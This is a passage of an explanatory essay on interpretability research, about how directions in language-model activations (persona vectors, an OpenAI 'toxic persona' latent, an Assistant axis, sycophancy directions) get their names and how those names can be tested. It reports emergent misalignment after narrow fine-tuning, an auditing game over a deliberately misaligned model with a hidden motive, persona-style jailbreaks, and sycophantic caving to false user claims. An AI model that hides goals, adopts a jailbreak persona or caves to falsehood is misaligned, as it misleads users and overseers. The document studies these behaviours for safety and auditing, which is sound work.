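Other tools are trained on questions and answers. *LatentQA* trains a decoder on activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers can work out from the context, such as what instructions a hidden system prompt contained. Adam Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles, and found that they perform better if they are first trained to reconstruct the text around an activation.

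Asking an oracle whether a direction represents evil supplies the trait word in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question moved the scores by about 10% either way. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers give more weight to unprompted descriptions because a question provides something to build a plausible answer around.

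Asking an open question avoids the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave an oracle one general request that didn't hint at the accounts readers would later choose between. Readers picked the true account somewhat less often from the oracle's answer than from an NLA's description of the same activation. The two tools also mentioned mostly different concepts, which suggests that an activation can have several useful descriptions. Naming a direction after a trait claims more than that the name is a useful description.

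### When a model names an injected concept

Researchers can also add a vector to a model's activations and ask the model what it notices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this with its 500 concept vectors, telling the model that researchers might have injected a thought. At one steering strength, Gemma3-27B reported a thought in 10.8% of the trials with an injection and also named it correctly in 4.6%. It reported none in the trials without one. After the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, the model reported a thought in 63.8% of the trials with an injection and also named it correctly in 24.1%, but it falsely reported one in 7.3% of the trials without an injection.

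When a model correctly names an injected concept that nobody mentioned in the conversation, its answer doesn't independently confirm the vector's name. The "bread" vector is named after the word in its "Tell me about" prompt, so if the model says "bread", we learn only that the vector still carries that word in another conversation. The researchers call it unsurprising that a model can output "bread" when someone adds a "bread" direction in a late layer. They concentrate on how the model notices an injection at all, which seems to depend on a largely separate mechanism. Noticing is the more remarkable ability, but it doesn't test the label, because a model could notice a mislabeled vector equally well.

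The problem is less extreme for persona vectors, which are computed from the model's behavior and exclude the prompt's tokens. *The Balloon Effect* suggests that they may still carry some trace of the trait word. If a model given an "evil" vector answers "evil", that answer is about equally likely whether the model is detecting the trait or a trace of the word. An unexpected answer is harder to attribute to the word used to find the vector. "Dread" was informative partly because nobody had supplied the word. For the same reason, "evil" would be stronger evidence of the trait if the vector had been built without the word, for example from harmful advice in plain language.

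The test on which Bazzani and Mossing's verbalizer got worse has the same limitation. It checks whether an NLA can name 58 injected concepts. This is a fair way to compare verbalizers, but it doesn't confirm what the vectors represent.

### The circle that remains

NLAs and MAEMs greatly reduce the dependence on naming, because the trait word can reach them only through the vector. But they are built from language models, which are good at guessing what text they are dealing with. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term "text inversion" for the usual objection that the tool may reproduce the text near an activation without showing how the model uses that activation. In some earlier tests of verbalizers, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that the descriptions added nothing to what could be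 inferred from the input text.

A persona vector averages over many responses, so there is no single text to recover. But a verbalizer could still identify the kind of text that went into the average. If its output were "a villain talking", that would correctly describe how the researchers made the vector, which is still only the weakest claim we can make with a label.

NLAs must do more than invert text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, in 32 phrasings. With almost every phrasing, the model did better when given a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions must have revealed information that was in the activations but missing from the model's answers based on the text.

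A verbalizer may also draw on knowledge already stored in its weights. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the model's training data, and those with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. The NLA's training text did not mention the motive. But the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

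Whether this shared origin is a fault depends on what the label is for. If the model uses "evil" partly for stage villains, its verbalizer probably does too, because it is a copy of the model. "Evil" is then a fair description of the direction as the model uses the word, but it will mislead a reader who associates the word with fraud or torture.

MAEMs have the advantage of not needing summaries written by Claude, which add another model's ideas about what activations contain. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also argue that an example can show a concept that a description would need words for. This helps if the direction corresponds to nothing in everyday language, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim fear may often be the case. An NLA would have to answer with the nearest English theme, whereas a MAEM could at least produce texts that share the unnamed property. Choosing a word for those texts would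 still reintroduce the category dependency.

Šekrst and Geld suggest using the reconstructor for a check that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the NLA's description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. One could edit the description of an "evil" vector in the same way, replacing "malicious" with "harmless" but keeping "theatrical", and see whether the model's advice improves. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the FVE was not evidence for the word "malicious".

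### A blind matching test

Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a researcher has 20 trait directions and a tool that turns each one into a few texts. A reader who doesn't know where the directions came from sees the texts for one direction, along with four labels in random order. One is the researcher's label and three are plausible rivals. For "evil", the rivals might be "theatrical", "gloomy" and "angry". If the reader only guesses, the expected number of matches and the standard deviation are

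$$20 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 5, \qquad \sqrt{20 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{3}{4}} \approx 1.9$$

If the reader matches 12, the score is 3.6 standard deviations above chance, and a guesser would do that well only about once in a thousand attempts. In that case, the texts must contain something that favors the researcher's labels over the rival labels. There was no judge's rubric through which the trait words could have produced this result.

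It doesn't follow that 12 labels are right. If the reader recognized $k$ directions and guessed the rest, we would expect

$$k + \frac{20 - k}{4} = 12, \qquad k \approx 9.3$$

So about three of the 12 matches are probably luck, and we can't tell which ones from the total. The eight misses may be more useful. If the reader chose "theatrical" for the directions named "evil", "cruel" and "ruthless", the researcher has a specific problem to look into.

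The odds of one in a thousand also assume that the 20 directions are independent. Suppose they fall into five families of four, such as "evil", "cruel", "ruthless" and "spiteful", and the reader gets each family entirely right or entirely wrong. A guesser would then match 12 or more about one time in ten. High scores also become more likely by chance if the reader can easily rule out some of the rivals. If guesses succeed 40% of the time, a guesser will match 12 or more in about 6% of tests. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' untrained model got 19.5% on concepts where pure guessing gives 10%, so a researcher should measure the chance level with a control like theirs.

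Even 20 matches out of 20 would show only that the labels fit better than the alternatives on the list. Most researchers would not have listed "dread" before a model produced it. The reader should therefore write down a description of the texts before seeing the four labels, so that an answer outside the list is possible.

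## Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A reader who describes a direction without knowing its name may still be describing a vector that someone built from a trait word. Some methods also avoid using trait words to find the direction. Researchers search a model's activations for directions that stand out in another way, such as how much they change during training or how much of the variation in the activations they account for, and name them afterwards.

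### How OpenAI found the "toxic persona"

Researchers at OpenAI were studying emergent misalignment, the broad malice that can follow narrow training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what this training had changed inside GPT-4o. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

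$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with at most 64 of the } a_i \text{ above zero}$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $a_i$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. The network learned 2.1 million directions, called latents, from GPT-4o's base model (the version before chat training) as that model processed 136 billion tokens of text. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction and used no list of concepts, so the latents had no names.

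The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects like health and car maintenance. They ran the original and the copies on the same 44 questions and computed how much each latent's average activation had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise. To find out which latents affected behavior, the researchers steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then adjusted each latent's steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and narrowed the list to ten. Latent #10 had the strongest effect. None of the nine latents that had risen more made the final list.

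The trait word was used again at this stage, because the grader that measured misalignment had to score "how evil the model is" from 1 to 5, using a list of what counts as evil. This is a selection dependency, but a weaker one than in the persona-vector recipe, because the scores could only select among directions that the autoencoder had already fixed. The rubric also didn't determine what kind of direction the search would find. Six of the final ten latents relate to sarcasm, directly or loosely, including sarcastic bad advice and scathing reviews. The standard recipe could not have returned mostly sarcasm from a rubric for evil.

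The 44 questions could also have introduced bias, because earlier researchers had chosen them to bring out misalignment. When Wang and colleagues instead ranked the latents by how much they rose on the fine-tuning data, latent #10 came 58th and the three main sarcasm latents came between 45th and 73rd. Two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000. Someone reading the first hundred latents would therefore have found #10 without testing for evil, but would not have known that it affected behavior more than the others.

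### The evidence for the name

Wang and colleagues named latent #10 "toxic persona" on the basis of five kinds of evidence.

| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Web text that activates the latent most | Quotes from morally questionable characters |
| Real chats that activate it most | Jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) and passages that users called offensive |
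| 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary prompts | The strongest activation on jailbreaks that give the model a new persona |
| GPT-4o's answers under steering | Replies in the style of a comically evil character |
| Output tokens that the direction favors | Words about killing, attacks and executions |

The jailbreaks are the best evidence that the latent represents a character rather than a trait. In some, the user asks for harmful information on the pretext of historical research or writing a novel, while in others the user tells the model to become an unrestricted character. If we pick one of each at random, the persona jailbreak activates the latent more strongly about 93% of the time. Both kinds are attempts to get forbidden content, so harmful intent alone doesn't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latent represents a simulated character with a consistent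 set of traits, but they didn't test harmless characters for comparison. Prompts to play a pirate or a grandmother would show whether #10 activates for transgressive characters or for role-play in general.

We might also expect an autoencoder to find a character. Suppose, as in the toy example, that malice in web text mostly comes from melodramatic villains. An autoencoder that can use only 64 latents per token would use one fewer by learning a single latent at $(1, 2)$ instead of separate ones for malice and melodrama. That latent would match the toy researcher's vector, even though no one had written a villain prompt. The mixture would come from the model's training text, and "villain" would be an accurate name for it, but "evil" would still be misleading.

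Latent #10 may represent cruel humor rather than a stage villain. The steered answers do sound like a villain's. When a user offered to grant one wish, the model wished for the power of life and death over everyone. But the web passages that Wang and colleagues print are different. In one, wartime airmen joke about firing on mansions. Another is a mock-patriotic history of Texas, and the third reports that students handed out drink holders with a joke about rape. All three involve jokes about cruelty, so "cruel humor" describes them at least as well as "toxic persona" does. That name would also fit the number of sarcasm latents on the list, although those latents resemble each other more than they resemble #10. Three passages are too few to decide between the names.

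Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 made it better at predicting the bad advice in every dataset and worse at predicting almost all of the good advice, a result that didn't depend on a reader or a grader. This helps explain why fine-tuning raised the latent, since using it reduced the training error. It doesn't help much with naming the latent, because a malicious character and a joker would both give bad advice about cars. Many of the wrong answers were cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor.

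The latent also picked up changes that the rubric for evil missed. It rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. This makes the latent useful for monitoring, whatever we call it, and shows that it isn't just a restatement of the grader's score.

### Tracing latents to web documents

If latents like #10 form when a model first learns from web text, the documents that produced them could help show what they represent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried this with four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. For each field, they took the 200 latents that differed most. They then read short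 explanations of these latents, written by language models from the passages that activate them, and chose about 30 latents per model whose explanations mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery.

The steering experiments were a fair test of the descriptions, even though the latents were chosen by those descriptions, because the descriptions came from text and the steering came later. If the descriptions had been worthless, the chosen latents would have done no better than random ones from the same pool. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues made this comparison, the best misalignment rate averaged 2.2% to 4.6% for chosen latents and at most 0.2% for random ones. A sinister description therefore made an effect more likely, but only a fifth of the chosen latents caused coherent misalignment.

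The researchers then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 effective latents. Three themes recurred among the top pages:

- fictional villains, often from fan sites
- domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse
- mockery, on almost any subject

The latent with the clearest villain profile was in Gemma 3 27B and had the strongest steering effect. Steering with it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most damaging fine-tuning.

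These pages are valuable evidence about names because most of their writers were not trying to illustrate a trait for a researcher. They support the name "villain" for some latents. The accounts of abuse suggest that other latents respond to domination even when nobody is being theatrical. But the ranking shows only which pages activate a latent, not which pages created it, so it is much the same test as the first row of the table above, run on more text. The pages also came from a public collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data. Showing that villain stories created a latent would require training a model without them, which was beyond the researchers' computing budget.

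The researchers fine-tuned models on the retrieved pages. This raised the targeted latent in 21 of 23 cases, as we would expect if the pages and the latent are related. The effect on behavior was much weaker. For three of the latents, the researchers had a model turn the pages into questions and answers while keeping the original content and tone. Fine-tuning on these never raised misalignment above 4.6%, and in that case a third of the answers were incoherent. When a model instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for material inspired by random pages. The subject of the pages therefore matters, but so does either the format or the model's way of writing. If the way of writing matters, these latents may fit a model's portrayal of villains better than human portrayals.

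### The main axis among 275 characters

An autoencoder breaks activations into millions of small pieces. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead looks for the few directions along which a set of vectors differs most. *The Assistant Axis* applies it to characters. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "leviathan", and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role into a vector $r_i$, or into two vectors if the model sometimes played the role fully and sometimes only partly. With $n$ vectors and an overall average $\bar{r}$, the first principal component is

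$$u_1 = \underset{\lVert u \rVert = 1}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big((r_i - \bar{r})\cdot u\big)^2$$

Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

In all three models, evaluators, reviewers and consultants were toward one end of the first component, and bards, ghosts and similar figures were toward the other. The researchers measured each role's cosine similarity with the component in each model, and these values had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. They interpreted the component as the distance from the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chat model to play.

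The researchers also ran a check that didn't rely on role names. They had the models answer the same questions without playing a role, then measured where the average activation fell among those for the roles. It was 3% of the full range from one end on the first component, but at least 27% from either end on each of the next nine.

"Plain-spoken versus theatrical" would fit these results too, because a model answering as itself is plain-spoken, and Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose when the researchers steered them far from the Assistant end. Qwen's behavior is better evidence for the original name, because it changed identity without becoming theatrical. When steered more mildly and prompted to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

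The difference between these names matters to Beckmann and Butlin, who use research on personas to propose new ways of deciding which minds, if any, a language model contains. An axis could support such a proposal if it separates characters, but would be much less relevant if it separates styles of speech.

The models may agree partly because all three received the same roles, prompts and questions. But this can't fully explain the agreement, because the models agreed less on later components, which came from the same materials. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and both were nearly uncorrelated with Gemma.

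### How the list of roles shapes the axis

PCA uses no trait word, but it can only work with the vectors it receives. Every component is a weighted sum of them:

$$u_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

So no component can point outside the space the chosen roles span. The mix of roles also affects which component comes first. In the toy model, suppose ordinary people are at $(0, 0)$, calm villains at $(1, 0)$, stage villains at $(1, 2)$ and harmless show-offs at $(0, 2)$.

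| Roles on the list, in equal numbers | First component |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people and stage villains | $(1, 2)$, malice mixed with melodrama |
| Ordinary people and calm villains | $(1, 0)$, malice |
| All four groups | $(0, 1)$, melodrama |

The model and formula are the same in each row, but the main axis is different. A list without calm villains reproduces the mislabeled "evil" vector.

The researchers developed the list of 275 roles in *The Assistant Axis* with Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote the prompts. A judge then used a separate rubric for each role to decide which answers counted as playing it. The method therefore still depends on predefined categories, but on 275 roles instead of a single word. The researchers acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete.

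*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applies PCA to a much narrower list of deceptive and honest personas and uses the first component to detect deception. It describes the resulting scores as unsupervised because PCA isn't given the persona labels, but whoever chose the personas had already supplied the contrast between deception and honesty.

Different lists of traits also lead to different axes. When *The Assistant Axis* repeated its analysis with 240 traits, the first component ran roughly from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter. Geng and colleagues used a different set of scales, and their two main axes were warmth and competence. The studies used different models, so the lists may not explain all of the difference. The 240-trait axis has mostly flattering words at one end and unflattering ones at the other, so it could also be named "desirable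 versus undesirable", much like the general factor that psychologists found in people's descriptions of themselves.

### Naming a component from its extremes

The researchers named the components by looking at which roles lay at each end. This was fairly easy for the first component, but for the third they put question marks after all three names: "solitary–relational?" for Gemma, "empathetic–blunt?" for Qwen and "passionate–robotic?" for Llama.

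A comparison of two versions of Gemma shows how easily such names can change. The researchers extracted components from the chat model and its base model, and the first three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts. But for each component, the lists of the five most extreme roles at each end had only three of ten roles in common. At one end of the second component, one version had a chef, a bartender, a playwright, an amateur and a podcaster, which suggests "informal". The other had an amateur, a chameleon, a presenter, a tutor and a teacher. Someone who saw only the second list might well have named the component after performing or explaining.

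The same comparison is the main evidence that the axes exist before a model is trained as an assistant. The base model processed answers that the chat model had already written, rather than generating its own in each role. The similar components therefore show that both versions represent the same text in similar ways, but not that the base model's own writing would vary along these axes.

In a steering experiment that tested base models more directly, the researchers added the Assistant direction from chat models to the corresponding base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer religious ones. The researchers took the categories for sorting the completions from summaries of them, so they didn't have to decide in advance what the direction would do. In a base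 model, "helpful professional" seems a better name for the direction than "Assistant".

For most of their experiments, however, the researchers used a difference in means instead of the first component. They subtracted the average role activation from the average activation of the model answering as itself, and called the result the Assistant Axis. They recommend this version because the first component may not correspond to the Assistant in every model. At the middle layer, its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, so the two could be up to about 45 degrees apart. Although PCA suggested the contrast, the researchers built the Assistant Axis to match its name.

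### When the main axis is not a trait

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, compared directions found with and without trait scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers in character. They turned these explanations into descriptions, put them into new prompts, and recorded the model's activations as it answered ten general questions.

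For each trait, Frising and Balcells used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the questionnaire scores. They also used singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA, to find the direction of greatest variation without using the scores. At the last token of the prompt, the two kinds of direction were almost perpendicular. They suggest that the direction of greatest variation contains no information about the traits.

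The angle alone doesn't show this. Llama's activations have 8,192 coordinates, and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular. Regression can also avoid a direction that contains plenty of information about a trait. Suppose $s$ is the trait score and $m$ is unrelated variation, such as topic. Let them be independent, with a variance of 1 each, and let the activation be

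$$h = (10s + 10m,\; m)$$

Almost all the variation is along the first coordinate, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the trait. But regression can recover the trait exactly by removing the topic:

$$s = 0.1\,h_1 - h_2$$

The regression direction is $(0.1, -1)$. Its cosine with the first coordinate is about 0.1, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular even though both carry information about the trait.

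The steering results are more informative. Some of the regression directions shifted the model's choice between extraverted and introverted statements, while the directions of greatest variation had no reliable effect. The regression directions also separated adjectives for opposite ends of each trait, even though the researchers had not used those adjectives to fit the directions. But even the successful steering stopped working when the prompt contained a character description, so it is weak evidence that the model has a lasting disposition.

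Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, also worked without trait labels at first, using real people's writing. They gave each person a list of 128 numbers and adjusted it until a frozen language model, conditioned on those numbers, better predicted that person's posts. They then had the conditioned model answer interview questions, and used a classifier trained on human posts to place each person on the four two-way Myers–Briggs personality scales. Given two people from opposite sides of a scale, the classifier put them in the right order about 78% of the time, so the numbers carried information about personality. But to find which direction corresponded to a given trait, the researchers trained further classifiers on the trait labels.

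A trait can also be present in a set of vectors without being one of the main ways they differ. A successful search with labels may therefore have found a real but minor pattern, and a search without labels may return directions that match no familiar trait. Frising and Balcells did not name their directions of greatest variation. To do so, someone would have to compare them with another set of scores or read the texts at their extremes, as Wang and colleagues did for latent #10. Either way, the name would come from words and categories people already had, even though no trait word was used to find the direction.

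## Testing a label against its rivals

A name for a direction is a hypothesis, whether a researcher chose it before the search or after. We can test the name by using it to predict which texts will produce activations far along the direction and what steering with it will change. If a direction represents sycophancy, a model's activations should lie much further along it when the model flatters a user or abandons a correct answer to please one than when it is simply kind or agrees with a user who is right. Without the last two cases for comparison, "warmth" or "agreement" might fit the results just as well. Tests of discriminant validity address the same problem in personality testing.

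A label can allow for some response in neighboring traits. When Feng and colleagues steered a model toward "nervous", its score for "careless" changed 18% as much as its score for "nervous". Such overlap may be part of how a model represents traits. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) forced its trait directions to be perpendicular, and steering became much less effective.

### Flattery, caving and justified agreement

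Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran a test of this kind. In their simplest task, a user proposes an answer to a sum and asks the model what it thinks. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct answer. The researchers defined two kinds of agreement:

$$\text{genuine: } y = c = y^*, \qquad \text{sycophantic: } y = c \neq y^*$$

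If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. To rule out ignorance as the cause, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when no user had proposed an answer. They also added praise, such as "You are brilliant", to some responses, whether or not the answer was right. Eight further datasets used facts about subjects such as cities and Spanish words instead of sums.

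They then computed a difference in means for each behavior. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

Steering also separated the behaviors. Averaged over layers, the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B by 16.6 percentage points, while the largest change in another behavior averaged 1.0 point. The separation was less clean for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding changes were 38.8 and 7.9 points.

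The effects were much smaller on harder material. On questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver's airport, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering. Strong steering raised this only to 52.7% or lowered it only to 45.3%, though it barely affected genuine agreement. In longer conversations, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns sooner, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts (0.14 and 0.10).

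These results are good evidence against treating "sycophancy" as one trait. A single "sycophancy" vector can still seem to work because it can average two directions and increase both behaviors. The hypothetical "evil" vector mixed cruelty and scheming in the same way.

### Agreement plus falsehood

"Sycophantic agreement" has a rival label too. Suppose the model represents only whether it is agreeing with the user, along a direction $A$, and whether its answer is true, along a perpendicular direction $T$. Sycophantic agreement then shifts the activation by $A - T$ and genuine agreement by $A + T$. Correct disagreement shifts it by $-A + T$, and incorrect disagreement by $-A - T$. With equal numbers of all four, the difference in means between each kind of agreement and everything else is

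$$v_{\text{syc}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(A - T), \qquad v_{\text{gen}} = \tfrac{4}{3}(A + T)$$

and the cosine between them is

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert^2 - \lVert T\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2 + \lVert T\rVert^2}$$

If the early layers hardly represent truth, $T$ is short and the cosine is close to 1. When $T$ is as long as $A$, the cosine is 0. Vennemeyer and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, but nothing in this model is specific to sycophancy.

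Steering could look selective for the same reason. Adding $A - T$ pushes the model toward agreement and toward falsehood. Both pushes favor repeating the user's mistake when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement may hardly change.

The researchers could compare these explanations using the four kinds of answer they already have. If $A$ and $T$ both have length 1, the projections on $A - T$ are proportional to 2 for sycophantic agreement, 0 for genuine agreement, 0 for incorrect disagreement and −2 for correct disagreement. A direction specific to sycophancy would give the last three about the same projection. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not determine how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. This comparison would help show whether their direction needs its own name.

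The name "sycophantic praise" is also more specific than the data support. The researchers had users introduce themselves as mathematics professors, so that calling them brilliant for a simple subtraction would clearly be excessive. The examples are unambiguous, but they include no deserved praise, so a direction for praise of any kind would have passed the same tests.

### The "loving" direction and sycophancy

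Sycophancy is harder to separate from kindness than from justified agreement. Sofroniew and colleagues linked a "loving" vector to sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived the vector from short stories about characters who feel love, then subtracted the average over 171 emotions. The stories had no user for the model to flatter.

In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and proposed checking the belief with a dated, sealed painting. Adding the "loving" vector made Claude call the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible". Subtracting the vector made it reject the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. The same trade-off between sycophancy and harshness appeared across the evaluation.

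"Sycophancy" would still be a poor name for this vector, because the vector was also active on all twelve of the researchers' emotional test prompts. These included a break-in and the death of a dog, where the user had no false belief for Claude to endorse. Even some of the passages that the researchers describe as sycophantic are close to ordinary tact. For example, one user thought their late grandfather was flickering the lights. The vector was most active when Claude acknowledged the comfort this gave, and less active when Claude then explained that brains are good at finding patterns. "Loving" fits all these cases better, and sycophancy would then be one of the vector's effects.

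A vector that researchers have already named "sycophancy" could consist largely of warmth and still pass the steering test, because more warmth can produce more sycophancy. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0 but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. The unintended change was 90% as large as the intended one, compared with 18% for "nervous" and "careless".

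Part of that loss came from overlap between the vectors. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered against sycophancy and toward warmth at the same time, warmth reached only 30.0. A method that corrected for the overlap raised it to 42.0 without changing the sycophancy score. Warmth was still well below its starting point, so correcting for the overlap didn't fully separate the traits.

Rival labels may be hard to separate because the traits they name are actually connected in models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original prompts and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief.

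*The Geometry of Yes* tested "people-pleasing" as a rival explanation for the link. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering with a direction for seeking approval and pleasing people raised sycophancy from about 20% to about 80%. After the researchers removed the part that this direction shared with "happy", "loving" and "proud", steering with the remainder left sycophancy at about 18%. In Qwen, that is closer to no effect than to the reversal the post describes. The positive-emotion direction still raised sycophancy after the researchers removed the part it shared with people-pleasing. Positive emotion therefore seems to matter more than approval-seeking, unless the first subtraction also removed part of what defines people-pleasing.

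A direct test of the name needs texts that are warm without caving and texts that cave without warmth. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took Reddit comments telling people that they had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite them to engage more kindly with the person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. If the rewritten comments lie much further along a "sycophancy" vector than the originals, the vector responds to kindness. The test also needs curt replies that give in, such as "Fine, it's 5". A vector for caving should respond to these even though they contain no warmth.

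### Who should score the test

Isley and colleagues also scored both versions of the comments on four common measures of social sycophancy, including validation and positivity. The kinder versions scored as more sycophantic, even though they still told the person they were in the wrong. A judge that also scores kindness as sycophancy would accept "sycophancy" as the label for a warmth vector. The evaluation dependency makes this more likely if the judge also receives the trait description used to produce the vector.

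An LLM judge can be very consistent and still fail to change its verdict when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven LLM judges by making small edits to texts. Some edits changed the quality being judged, and others did not. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when they should, but only 0.319 for changing it when they should. Before using a judge to test a label, a researcher could run the same check with pairs of texts that differ only in whether the model gives in.

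Another option is to give the judge behavioral criteria instead of the trait description. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures excessive praise in steps. A model finds each sentence that praises the user and rates how strong the praise is. The measure then subtracts the amount that would be reasonable given the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability, so praise that suits a five-year-old who solves a sum can be excessive for an engineer.

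The researchers compared the measure with human judgments using AUROC, the probability that a random excessive response scores higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure reached 0.919, compared with 0.700 for a GPT-5.4 judge that was given the whole conversation and produced a general verdict. The researchers had fitted the measure to their own annotations, which gave it an advantage even on new examples. But it also matched the judgments of two experienced teachers, who had received only a definition of praise, better than the GPT-5.4 judge did (0.843 compared with 0.699).

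The teachers agreed with each other at 0.581 and with the researchers at 0.454, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People outside the project could recognize excessive praise, but they drew the line in a slightly different place. A label that depends on the researchers' threshold for "excessive" is therefore less secure than one that holds under either group's judgments.

Criteria can also be easy to apply but describe the wrong thing. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists used a fixed scoring sheet without knowing which model they were scoring or what the LLM judge had decided. They and the judge gave the same score on 91.8% of items. This shows the judge applies the sheet well, but the psychologists could not reject the sheet itself. The same limit applies to *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), where human raters used the judge's exact rubric, though they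 didn't know which texts came from a steered model.

Like the reader in the blind matching test, raters testing a name should not know the trait word. They should describe the steered answers in their own words. Several people should read each answer, because such ratings will be noisy. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which human ratings of steered text correlated with each other at only 0.57, about the same as with an LLM judge. A researcher could use the raters' descriptions to choose rival labels, then write behavioral criteria for each rival and have an LLM apply them to a larger set of new answers.

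For some behaviors, no judge is necessary. Whether a model repeated a false sum is a matter of comparing $y$ with $c$ and $y^*$.

### What a blind psychologist's ratings establish

Zeng and colleagues' July 2026 audit of persona vectors covered 53 traits, 17 of which concerned how a clinician might respond to a patient. A board-certified psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results judged seven of these 17 desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were strong defaults in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was a default. The only mismatch was an exploratory style, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation but the models didn't strongly show by default.

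Because the psychologist was blind to the results, we can rule out the possibility that they adjusted their judgments to match the models. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. If we picked six of the 17 traits at random, the chance that all six would be among the seven desirable ones is

$$\binom{7}{6} \Big/ \binom{17}{6} = \frac{7}{12{,}376} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}800}$$

The psychologist judged whether the traits were desirable, not whether the vectors were named correctly. If the "empathy" vector really represented a soothing tone, the psychologist would still have called empathy desirable, and the match could have been the same.

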